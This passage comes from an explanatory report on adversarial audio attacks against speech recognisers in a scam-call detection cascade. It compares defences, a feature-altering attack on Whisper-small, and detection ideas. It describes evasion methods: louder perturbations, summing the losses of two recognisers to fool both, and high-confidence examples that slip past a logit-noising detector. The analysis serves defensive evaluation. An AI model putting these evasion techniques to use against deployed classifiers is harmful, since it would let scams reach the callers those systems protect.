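The merged version is "please call the doctor today", which is correct although all three transcripts contain a mistake.

The table shows how much these defences degrade DeepSpeech 2's performance and what an attacker who knew about them could still do. The compression and smoothing results come from Olivier and Raj, and the vocoder results from Żelasko and colleagues.

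| Defence | Clean word error rate | What the attacker still achieved | Extra work per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 8% to 9% | Chosen sentence, with noise at 16 dB instead of 27 dB | One compression |
| Vocoder, plus training on noisy speech | 10.9% to 17.5% | A ruined transcript, but not the chosen sentence | One resynthesis |
| Smoothing with a vote, plus training on noisy speech | 8% to 14% | Nearly the chosen sentence, with noise at 8 dB instead of 27 dB | 16 transcriptions and a merge |

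Smoothing forces an attacker to use very loud noise to hide a command, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, where the noise has about 40% of the speech's amplitude. It gives much less protection against an attacker who only wants to garble the transcript. At 35 dB, where the noise is close to inaudible, the smoothed recogniser still got 34% of words wrong, compared with 63% without the defence. The 16 transcriptions can run at the same time, but merging them slows down quickly as their number grows and isn't practical for more than about 50.

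Olivier and Raj also derived a certificate. If a noisy copy's transcript is within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability *p*, this stays more likely than not for any perturbation whose total size is below

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the strength of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Proving it for one recording takes tens of thousands of transcriptions. The result would also be weak. With *p* at 99% and a three-second recording, *R* corresponds to noise about 50 dB below the speech, quieter than most attacks need. And a guarantee of at most 10% wrong words still allows the one wrong word that changed the verdict in the scam example.

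### An attack that doesn't add noise

Most of these defences assume that the attacker adds a small noise to the waveform. The June 2026 attack by Liao and colleagues rebuilds the sound from shifted internal features, so the individual pressure readings can change a lot while the speech sounds much the same. They prepared the attack on an undefended Whisper-small, then tried it on defended versions. The table compares word error rates with those for the strongest of the noise-based attacks they tested against most of the defences:

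| Whisper-small with | No attack | Added noise | Altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.8% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training (four versions) | 5.7% to 5.9% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 67.2% to 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model | 6.2% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| Voting over different numerical precisions | 4.8% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

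Adversarial training halved the damage from added noise with very little loss of accuracy on clean speech, but it hardly reduced the damage from altered features. The other defences did little better, and two of them were about equally weak against both attacks. Results on Mandarin were similar. Speech rebuilt without the attack's loss had a word error rate of only 6.6%, so rebuilding the sound did not itself cause the damage.

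The defences failed against an attack that wasn't designed to get round them, and an adaptive attack should do at least as well. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47% and judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. In a small test through a loudspeaker, the recogniser's error rate was 78.2%, against 7.5% for unaltered speech. The attack only garbles transcripts, and the paper doesn't show that it can make the recogniser output a chosen sentence.

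### What can a cascade add?

A cascade's developer could run two different recognisers and compare their transcripts. Żelasko and colleagues' transfer tests give this some support. Recordings that made one recogniser write the attacker's sentence never came close to doing so on the other, so the transcripts would have disagreed. But nobody in those tests was trying to fool both recognisers. An attacker who has both models can add their losses together, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the partial and full transcripts. The comparison remains untested as a defence until someone tries this attack.

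It would also raise false alarms, because two recognisers that each get 5% of words wrong could disagree on up to 20 words in an innocent 200-word call. Running the classifier on both transcripts and flagging the call only if the results differ would avoid most of these. This mainly needs more computing power, since the recognisers can run in parallel and the delay depends only on the slower one.

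The developer could instead pass the recogniser's uncertainty to the classifier. In the earlier scam example, losing the word "transfer", which has a weight of 1.4, lowered the score to −0.2. If the recogniser also output a 40% probability for "transfer", the classifier could add 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, raising the score to 0.36, which is enough to flag the call.

Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, found that the recogniser's top-scoring letter usually leads by a smaller margin in adversarial examples than in ordinary speech. Their detector adds noise to the letter scores and checks whether the transcript changes. It detected every attack delivered as a file and over 95% of those played through the air, without running the network again. But those attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could require the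 planted letters to outscore the alternatives by a wide margin, and Olivier and Raj warn that adversarial examples can be made with very high confidence.

If the classifier received the audio as well as the transcript, the attacker would have to make both support the same wrong verdict. That should be harder than changing the transcript alone, but how much harder is unknown, and processing the audio requires running another model.

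None of these additions helps against a scammer who rewords the script, so the text classifier has to detect the scam. Bethany and colleagues' method of simplifying the wording before classification still needs to be tested against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.
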